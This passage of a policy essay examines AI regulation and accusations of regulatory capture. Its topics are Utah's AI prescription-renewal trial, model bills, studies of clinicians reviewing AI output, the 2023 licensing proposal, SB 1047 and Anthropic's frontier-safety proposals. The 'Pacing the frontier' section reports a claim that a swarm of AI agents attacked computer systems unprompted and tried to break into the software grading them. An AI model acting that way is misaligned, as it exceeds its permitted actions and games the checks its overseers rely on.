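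Disclosure rules can also encourage clinics to use human review. Another California law, passed in 2024, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed it.

### Utah's trial of automatic renewals

Utah decided to test whether a person was needed to renew prescriptions. On January 6, 2026, the state signed an agreement that lets an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew them. The agreement is part of a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which officials waive particular rules for a limited time so that a company can try out a technology. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

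The agreement reduces physician review in stages. Physicians approve the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them. They check the next 1,000 soon after the AI issues them, and after that only a random sample. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), each stage must prove safe before the next begins, and the AI must pass any complicated case to a physician.

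The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was running. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). All 11 were physicians or physician assistants, whose work includes renewing prescriptions, but they did not mention that interest. The state refused the next day, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and denying any financial interest in the outcome.

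The objection still improved the trial. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the trial's list of medicines included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Officials later removed several medicines in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. The board also had support from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that earns nothing from prescriptions. Its letter is therefore better evidence than the one from the American College of Physicians (2026), which urged the board to preserve physician oversight.

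However, the board compared the AI with good practice rather than usual practice. Many clinics let nurses or pharmacists renew routine medicines under a written protocol, with no fresh assessment by a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) uses the fairer comparison when it considers whether the AI should need a patient's full health record. It weighs the benefits of that access against the information American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription.

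Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's first five months of results. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician to review those agreed with about 66, and a second physician's review of the rest raised the number approved by at least one of them to about 70. The AI passed the other 28 to a clinician, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about 9 of them. The system's mistakes therefore seem to have been mostly needless delays. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and counting a renewal as correct when only one of two doctors approved it is generous. The state has begun an independent review.

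Later figures are less impressive. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, Nonalgorithmic reports. The company says it has seen no adverse events, but if one renewal in 500 caused serious harm, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of seeing none in 600 renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state does not yet have robust evidence of benefits either. According to Tanner, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November. After ten months, the trial had tested the AI only under doctors' supervision and had not reached the question it was set up to answer.

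### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to go much further. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), its template for state bills, would let companies get a licence for AI that can "independently diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" without a person approving each case. Under its purpose clause, regulators should protect patients' health, not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions".

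To enforce that principle, the bill creates a nine-member board appointed by the governor. Four members are licensed health care providers, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. A state official would need approval from two-thirds of the board to adopt a rule that materially restricts what the AI may do or makes it much harder to enter the market, but could loosen a rule without such a vote. Two-thirds is six votes, so the four experts could block a restriction even if the other five members supported it. To adopt a restriction, the official would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

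The bill would also benefit companies in other ways. If the state did not decide on an application by the deadline, usually 90 days, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence if it swore that it met the minimum requirements. During the trial period, the bill would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of licensed AI, and insurers could not refuse to cover a necessary service solely because an AI had provided it.

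The bill contains real protections for patients. Companies must carry malpractice insurance, tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, report on its performance every year, and show that it does at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician before they get a full licence. They may not show advertisements during a consultation. The August version dropped two protections that were in the January version, *The AI Medical Services Act*. One barred companies from nudging patients toward a particular drug for profit, and the other required an AI that recommended an affiliated business to offer at least two independent alternatives. But the August version is stricter about licensing, because companies must apply for a full licence after the trial period, whereas the January version provided for automatic conversion once the board was satisfied.

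The Cicero Institute has been open about whom the design serves. Its memo to innovators, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), includes the heading "Investor Certainty & Anti-Protectionism". Lonsdale, the institute's founder, also runs a venture capital firm, 8VC, and in *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America* he introduced the firm's white paper on health care AI as a "battle plan to upend a broken system". The bill is therefore a dual-purpose rule that could bring care to people in places without enough doctors and would bring revenue to the kind of companies 8VC invests in. Adam Meier, the institute's director for health policy, told Perrone that opposition came mainly from economic interests and worries about jobs. That is partly true of the doctors, but economic interests also explain some of the support.

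A rule against regulatory capture should also guard against capture by newcomers. This bill makes it hard for physicians to shape the rules in their own favor, but much easier for AI companies. Those companies would also hold most of the data needed to prove that a restriction was justified. A more even-handed bill would require the same evidence and the same majority to loosen a safety rule as to tighten one.

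Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among mostly conservative legislators, has posted the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft. In October the AMA published a framework that accepts AI in clinical roles, provided that authority is "earned through evidence". That concession deserves some weight because the AMA had more to lose from it than most. But the framework would authorise an AI system for one defined function, whereas Cicero would make the company a health care provider. Azra Bihorac, a physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, prefers the AMA's approach.

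### Does the required clinician improve care?

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women suggests that software can replace some of the human work in reading mammograms. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that the AI-supported screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

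A law requiring two radiologists for every scan would have kept the less effective method and protected a good deal of radiologists' work. But every scan in the trial still had at least one human reader, so the result isn't evidence for removing human readers entirely.

AI has outperformed physicians by a larger margin in diagnosis by dialogue. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Microsoft was testing its own product, and a simulated patient never forgets a symptom or refuses a test. The study also did not examine how well physicians would review the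 AI's answers, which is what these laws require them to do.

A review could make the results worse. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would be right in 83 and wrong in 17. A reviewer who caught a third of its errors would correct about 6 cases, but would do more harm than good if they also overruled more than 6 correct answers.

Clinicians do overrule good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, because they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The researchers concluded that it was usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reported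 a similar result with 50 physicians and a chatbot. Physicians who could use the chatbot had a median score of 76 percent, and those with ordinary reference tools scored 74 percent. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with ordinary tools.

People who supervise machines also accept bad advice from them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists scans with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Supervisors of driverless cars have trouble staying alert, but the suggestions misled these radiologists even though they were paying attention.

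Fear of lawsuits could also weaken the protection that human review provides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Radiologists who know this have a reason to defer to the software, and one who always defers adds the cost of a salary without protecting patients. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8 percent, so telling juries about error rates might protect clinicians who use their own judgement.

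### What counts as a review

Few of these laws define review closely enough to exclude a signature after 1.2 seconds. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to do so in a draft law published on November 24, 2026. The draft would require a clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reached them, with the power to change or reject it. It would not count checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form was complete, or letting an output go ahead unless somebody objected. It would also exclude review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

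This definition would help most against insurers, since a company that wanted to refuse care would have to pay for a real decision. It would also create a lot of paid work for clinicians. A three-minute review by a physician who costs $150 an hour costs $7.50, nearly twice what a Utah patient pays for a renewal.

The draft would let an AI act in Utah before a clinician has reviewed its output, but only in the sandbox. Whoever controlled the AI, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice just as a clinician could, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability. A company facing that liability would have a financial reason to prevent errors even if the law did not require it to employ any doctors.

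## The 2023 proposal to license AI developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license developers of the most powerful AI models. Congress never adopted the proposal, and Altman later turned against it. But it prompted the first widespread accusation that AI companies were using safety to keep out competitors. Opponents of a later bill made similar accusations, even though most of the largest companies opposed that bill too.

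### What Altman, Microsoft and a group of researchers proposed

At the hearing on May 16, a senator asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted outside audits and mandatory safety tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. His other remarks were more tentative. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him saying that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the phrase "licensing or registration requirements". The difference is large because the government could refuse a model under licensing but would only learn of its existence under registration.

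Nine days later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call in a policy blueprint. Developers would need a licence to train or release a highly capable model, which would involve notifying the regulator of large training runs and letting outside experts test the model. Microsoft also proposed licensing the data centres that ran such models.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the most careful version of the proposal that summer, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They compared AI with aviation, banking and medicines, where companies need permission before they act. They proposed a licence to release frontier AI widely and possibly another to develop it, since thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could use it internally. They supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, and only if other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate.

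The safety evidence in 2023 consisted mostly of forecasts. Microsoft reported that outside testers had found OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude incapable of evading human oversight. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model then in use had abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. They wanted institutions ready before one did, which is reasonable when a danger might appear suddenly. But nobody could point to a disaster that a licence would have prevented.

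### How a licence could protect large developers

Much of the cost of a licence doesn't depend on the size of the company, because a developer needs roughly the same tests, security staff and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year, and every developer keeps 15 percent of its revenue as profit before paying for it.

| | Large firm | Challenger | Small firm |
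|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2,000 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Profit with no licensing | $300 million | $22.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Profit if every firm needs a licence | $290 million | $12.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| Profit if the small firm is exempt | $290 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |

The licence costs the large firm 0.5 percent of its revenue and the small firm 20 percent, which is enough to put the small firm out of business. The large firm doesn't automatically gain from that. If half of the small firm's customers switched to it, they would bring in $25 million of revenue but less than $4 million of profit, so three such rivals would have to close before the large firm recovered the cost of its licence. It would recover the cost more easily if weaker competition let it raise its prices by 0.5 percent.

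With an exemption for small firms, the licence is a modest burden on the large firm and no burden on the small one. But the challenger is worse off, because it loses 44 percent of its profit just as it becomes big enough to threaten the leader. An exemption therefore protects start-ups but can still shield incumbents from the companies most likely to overtake them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs, which would help.

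At the hearing, Altman asked for smaller companies to be exempt. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the simplest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent.

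A threshold based on computing power also becomes stricter over time unless officials raise it. If computing gets 30 percent cheaper every year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $24 million in four years, and smaller firms that legislators never meant to cover will need licences. A threshold based on abilities avoids this problem, but someone has to test a model to know whether the threshold applies.

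### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Licensing could have affected these models more than any others. Under Microsoft's plan, developers would have deployed powerful models in licensed data centres, but a developer can't control where people run a model once they have downloaded it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not releasing it openly until doing so appeared sufficiently safe.

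There is a safety reason to restrict the open release of models, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. But companies that sell access to their models also have a commercial reason to dislike competitors who give theirs away. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI kept its best models on its own servers both to watch for misuse and to help protect its intellectual property.

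Microsoft rents out data centres, so a rule requiring powerful models to run in licensed ones would have suited it. It said that other operators could qualify and that developers would have several to choose from. But operators would have had to meet demanding security requirements and check who their customers were, both of which carry fixed costs.

At the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether he worried about so few companies controlling AI. Altman saw both danger and benefit in it. He said consumers needed a choice, but that fewer companies at the leading edge would be easier to watch. This is a legitimate safety argument for concentration, though Altman's own company would have been one of the few.

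### The charge of capture

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accusation most forcefully, in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He borrowed Yandle's Bootleggers and Baptists but set the story during Prohibition. In his version, the Baptists sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were executives who stood to profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He argued that bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, because the biggest banks were much larger by 2023. However, the law may not have caused that growth.

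Andreessen also classed some of the Baptists as bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to warn about AI. But he conceded that exposing motives is not enough and that people should judge the arguments on their merits. He then called the fear that AI could kill everyone a "category error", arguing that software is not alive and wants nothing. This is a weak argument, since a machine does not have to be alive to cause a disaster.

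Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in the autumn that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he told the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that Hinton and fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models, which is the role of the Baptists in Yandle's theory.

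Yandle was less certain who was a Baptist and who was a bootlegger, and allowed that one person might be both. He wrote in Reason that Altman's appeal might be altruistic, but that a market sheltered by government could give OpenAI an advantage while it helped write the standards for everyone else. He also worried that if regulators and companies examined new products together, competitors could learn one another's plans.

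The proposal's supporters had raised the danger before most of these critics did. At the hearing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favoured an agency, warned that strict rules might do little except "keep out the little players". Anderljung and colleagues listed both capture and the concentration of power among the risks of their own plan. They reasoned that regulators would need experts, many of whom work for the companies. They recommended strong competition enforcement and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any government acted. Eight of the 24 authors gave an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their admission therefore deserves more weight than the same warning from a rival, but their plan still warrants scepticism, as does any proposal written partly by the people it would regulate.

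### Who had something to sell

Many people who wanted strict rules had little to gain from them. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which does not fit a conspiracy of large technology companies. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a non-profit research institute, also called for licensing. The public had no stake in any developer's market share, and in two American surveys that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 52 and 70 percent of respondents supported advance approval of some AI systems. The capture theory can't explain this support, though the support doesn't show that licensing would have worked.

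The critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, and Meta, LeCun's employer, was releasing open-weight models. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) urged governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, but not the underlying models. He closed the letter by advertising a course made with a company in which his investment fund held a stake. By the standard they applied to Altman, the critics' warnings are also weaker evidence, though Ng's point about start-ups and open models holds regardless of who makes it.

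Their theory also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's conduct in Europe. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to weaken its AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. The company had argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. A company that wanted heavy regulation to crush small competitors would have had less reason to lobby for weaker rules.

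OpenAI's support for licensing in the United States is easy to reconcile with its resistance to some rules in Europe. Altman told the Senate that licences were meant for the far more powerful systems that might come later, not for the models of 2023. In Europe, OpenAI was resisting obligations that could have applied to products it already had. Both positions spared its existing products, so the episode weakens the claim that OpenAI wanted to be regulated and does little to show that its proposal was disinterested.

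Small companies also sought favourable rules. Mistral, a French start-up that releases open-weight models, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. Its lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder and former senior official previously known as a critic of the technology industry.

### What researchers found about industry influence

That example comes from *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers asked them what outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how companies tried to bring those outcomes about.

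Most of the experts feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted that this applied to AI. One said that AI companies had no reason to build barriers around products that did not yet make money. The other said that regulation could hardly be a barrier to entry when a training run cost a billion dollars. In the example above, a $10 million licence would add only 1 percent to that cost.

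The argument about profits has become weaker because the leading developers now have large revenues to protect. The argument about training costs is stronger for companies trying to match the leaders, but it doesn't apply to smaller developers who build cheaper models or adapt open ones.

The experts also disagreed about why some companies ask for rules. One thought that some of these companies sincerely cared about public safety. Another suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to spend more. A company with this motive would ask for exactly the safeguards it already had, so observers could check for the motive by comparing its proposal with its published policies.

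Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more concerned about subtler influence. *Agenda-setting*, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct lobbying came up in 13. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, had made a similar complaint in the 2023 dispute, saying that large companies used talk of extinction to promote their products and strengthen their position.

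Wei and colleagues also observed that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. Their sample was small, and they recruited it partly through contacts. Advocates of regulation may also notice weak rules more readily than barriers to entry. But the finding fits Moss and Carpenter's judgement that industries now mostly push for less regulation. In September 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had long warned about AI, said that technology companies had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*).

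### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to examine the choice Ng described between regulating models and regulating their applications. In the game, a developer builds a general model and chooses how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, then improves the model and sells it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

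A simplified example with invented figures, covering only safety, shows how a rule can backfire. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $20 million, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds x points pays x² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 5 points, so the product has 10 points and brings in $200 million. Each company receives $100 million and pays $25 million in costs, leaving a profit of $75 million.

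Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 9 points. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must supply all 9 points to sell anything. The developer's profit rises to $90 million, the specialist's falls to $9 million, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

If the regulator instead requires at least 6 points from the developer, the specialist still adds 5 and the product reaches 11. If it requires 7 from the developer and 14 in the finished product, each company adds 7 and earns $91 million, more than with no rule. Neither would have added that much on its own, because each would have paid the whole cost of its extra effort and received half of the benefit.

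Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule can backfire in a broad class of such games, but only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies only to the developer. This counts against regulating only the uses of models, which Ng recommended and IBM's witness favoured at the 2023 hearing. The result also complicates the charge of capture, since companies might sincerely welcome a rule that makes everyone invest more. But the game has only one developer, so it can't show whether a licence would keep others out. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is doubtful when the harm would fall on other people.

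### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have set safety rules for AI developers without requiring a licence. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year from 2026, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to a catastrophe. The dollar threshold would have kept the bill from covering start-ups as computing became cheaper.

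OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed this bill, though large developers who wanted regulation to protect them from small ones should have liked or at least tolerated it. OpenAI, which had asked for federal licensing the year before, said that the federal government should make such rules. Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill as a threat to start-ups, most of which it would have exempted. Ng and LeCun also opposed it and had a better argument, which was that the developer of an open-weight model could have been liable for harm that someone else caused with a modified copy. The amended bill would have shifted that responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million on the modification.

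Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose own employers would have borne costs under it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's endorsement is more persuasive because the company would have had to comply, but it already published a safety policy and might have gained from making its competitors do the same.

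The most specific charge of self-interest was against Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety. The center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tested AI systems for safety. Critics said that a law requiring audits would bring the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Divesting removed his financial motive without changing the bill, and it answered the charge better than any defence of his sincerity would have.

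Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, days after he had vetoed the second driverless truck bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The cost threshold had answered the complaint about start-ups, but it became a reason to reject the bill. Newsom had a point, since cost is an imperfect guide to danger, but a bill without the threshold would have faced a much stronger complaint about small firms. He also mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

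### What became of licensing

By late 2026 Congress had not created an agency to license AI developers. Altman himself told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". Legislators and companies had moved on to disclosure, outside testing and the preemption of state laws.

The accusation of capture probably made licensing harder to defend, but it is hard to say how much. The companies that had proposed licences stopped asking for them, a new administration took office in 2025, and opponents increasingly argued that regulation would help China catch up. Any of these might have been enough to end the proposal. A company that wanted licensing in order to exclude competitors would also have had more reason to keep asking for it as its revenue grew.

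Licences for AI did survive in medicine, where the Cicero Institute's model bill would use them for the opposite purpose, to let newcomers in.

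## AI companies and the rules they asked for in 2025 and 2026

After the licensing idea faded, accusations of regulatory capture centered on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had asked for regulation more often than any other large developer. In September 2026 critics accused it of seeking rules that would hold back its rivals. Five weeks later, the leak of a bill it had drafted led to the opposite accusation, that it wanted rules too weak to restrain itself.

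### Sacks and the start-up exemption

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53, California's successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The new bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and mainly made the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but could not wait for one.

On October 14 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups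 were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

That answer works for start-ups that build apps on Claude, because they are Anthropic's customers. A start-up that trains its own model is a competitor, and Anthropic has no commercial reason to protect it. The exemption does protect both kinds while they are small. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue has a reason to complain, since a fixed cost like the $10 million licence in the 2023 example would take 2 percent of its revenue. But publishing a safety protocol costs far less than that, so Sacks's charge was weak as applied to SB 53.

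### Three proposals in June 2026

Congress received three competing plans for frontier AI in the first ten days of June 2026. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The second plan was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. They would also have had to undergo audits by organisations licensed by CAISI, according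 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The audits built on a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Developers would not have needed government approval before release, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains, so the scheme was much lighter than the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023.

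Most of the resistance concerned preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

On June 10, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with no sales, the sort of company most likely to overtake the leaders. Covered developers would test their models for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. They would also publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and engage at least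 one independent evaluator.

Anthropic already published risk reports and detailed descriptions of its new models. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had suspected that large companies would try to write their existing practices into law, and much of the framework fits that suspicion. But Anthropic also proposed fines that rise with worldwide revenue and a way for the government to stop dangerous models, which would affect the leading developers first. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would face new accusations of wanting to lock in its dominance.

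### Pacing the frontier

Those accusations came in August, when Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei defended himself in a social media post, which The Code archived, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour small ones.

In mid-September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was helping to build its own successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to break into the software grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage within a year.

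His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with the government's help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

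Sacks replied that the companies wanted a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) ran under a similar demand that companies stop pretending antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel". Karpf (2026) made a related objection from the other political side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

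A limit on the pace of development can help or hurt the leader, depending on whom it covers. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. If a limit cuts everyone's speed by a third, the rival needs nine months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead grows. If the same limit covers only the leader, the rival catches up in 18 months. Amodei's limits would cover Anthropic's closest rivals but not smaller companies. His claim to be helping small developers is therefore plausible, and so is the suspicion that Anthropic would gain on OpenAI and Google.

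But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies competed with Anthropic, both responded favourably. If the plan had mainly locked in Anthropic's lead, they would probably have objected. Their support fits the cartel theory better, because a cartel benefits all its members. Companies that slow down together save on training costs without losing customers to one another, while customers wait longer for better products.

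A cartel would need the outside evaluators too, so having them doesn't show that the limit is meant for safety. Stigler argued in a 1964 article that cartels break down when members can't tell who is cheating. A better test is who sets the limit. If the companies agree on it among themselves, they can choose whatever suits them, whereas Congress could impose a limit that none of them wanted.

### The antitrust suit

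On September 18 four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI, in breach of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. The subscribers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, which suggests that he did not think he could lawfully agree yet. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver helps the plaintiffs more. They still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives can publicly praise the same idea without making one. The plaintiffs also have a financial interest, because a successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the loss.

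If the companies did make an agreement, a safety rationale might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

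An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress give legal protection to companies that cooperate responsibly on safety, and says regulators could help without a new law. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, but weigh the benefits of others against the harm to competition. Regulators could announce that they will weigh benefits against harm when they judge honest cooperation on safety research. That would protect companies that share test results, but probably not companies that agree to delay a product. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

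Companies would not need an antitrust waiver to follow a speed limit set by Congress, because obeying a law is not an agreement between competitors. Amodei turned to legislation in November, but by then Politico had published another bill with Anthropic's name on it.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would do

Politico published the confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been giving to members of Congress on October 16, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework and that Congress should act on them.

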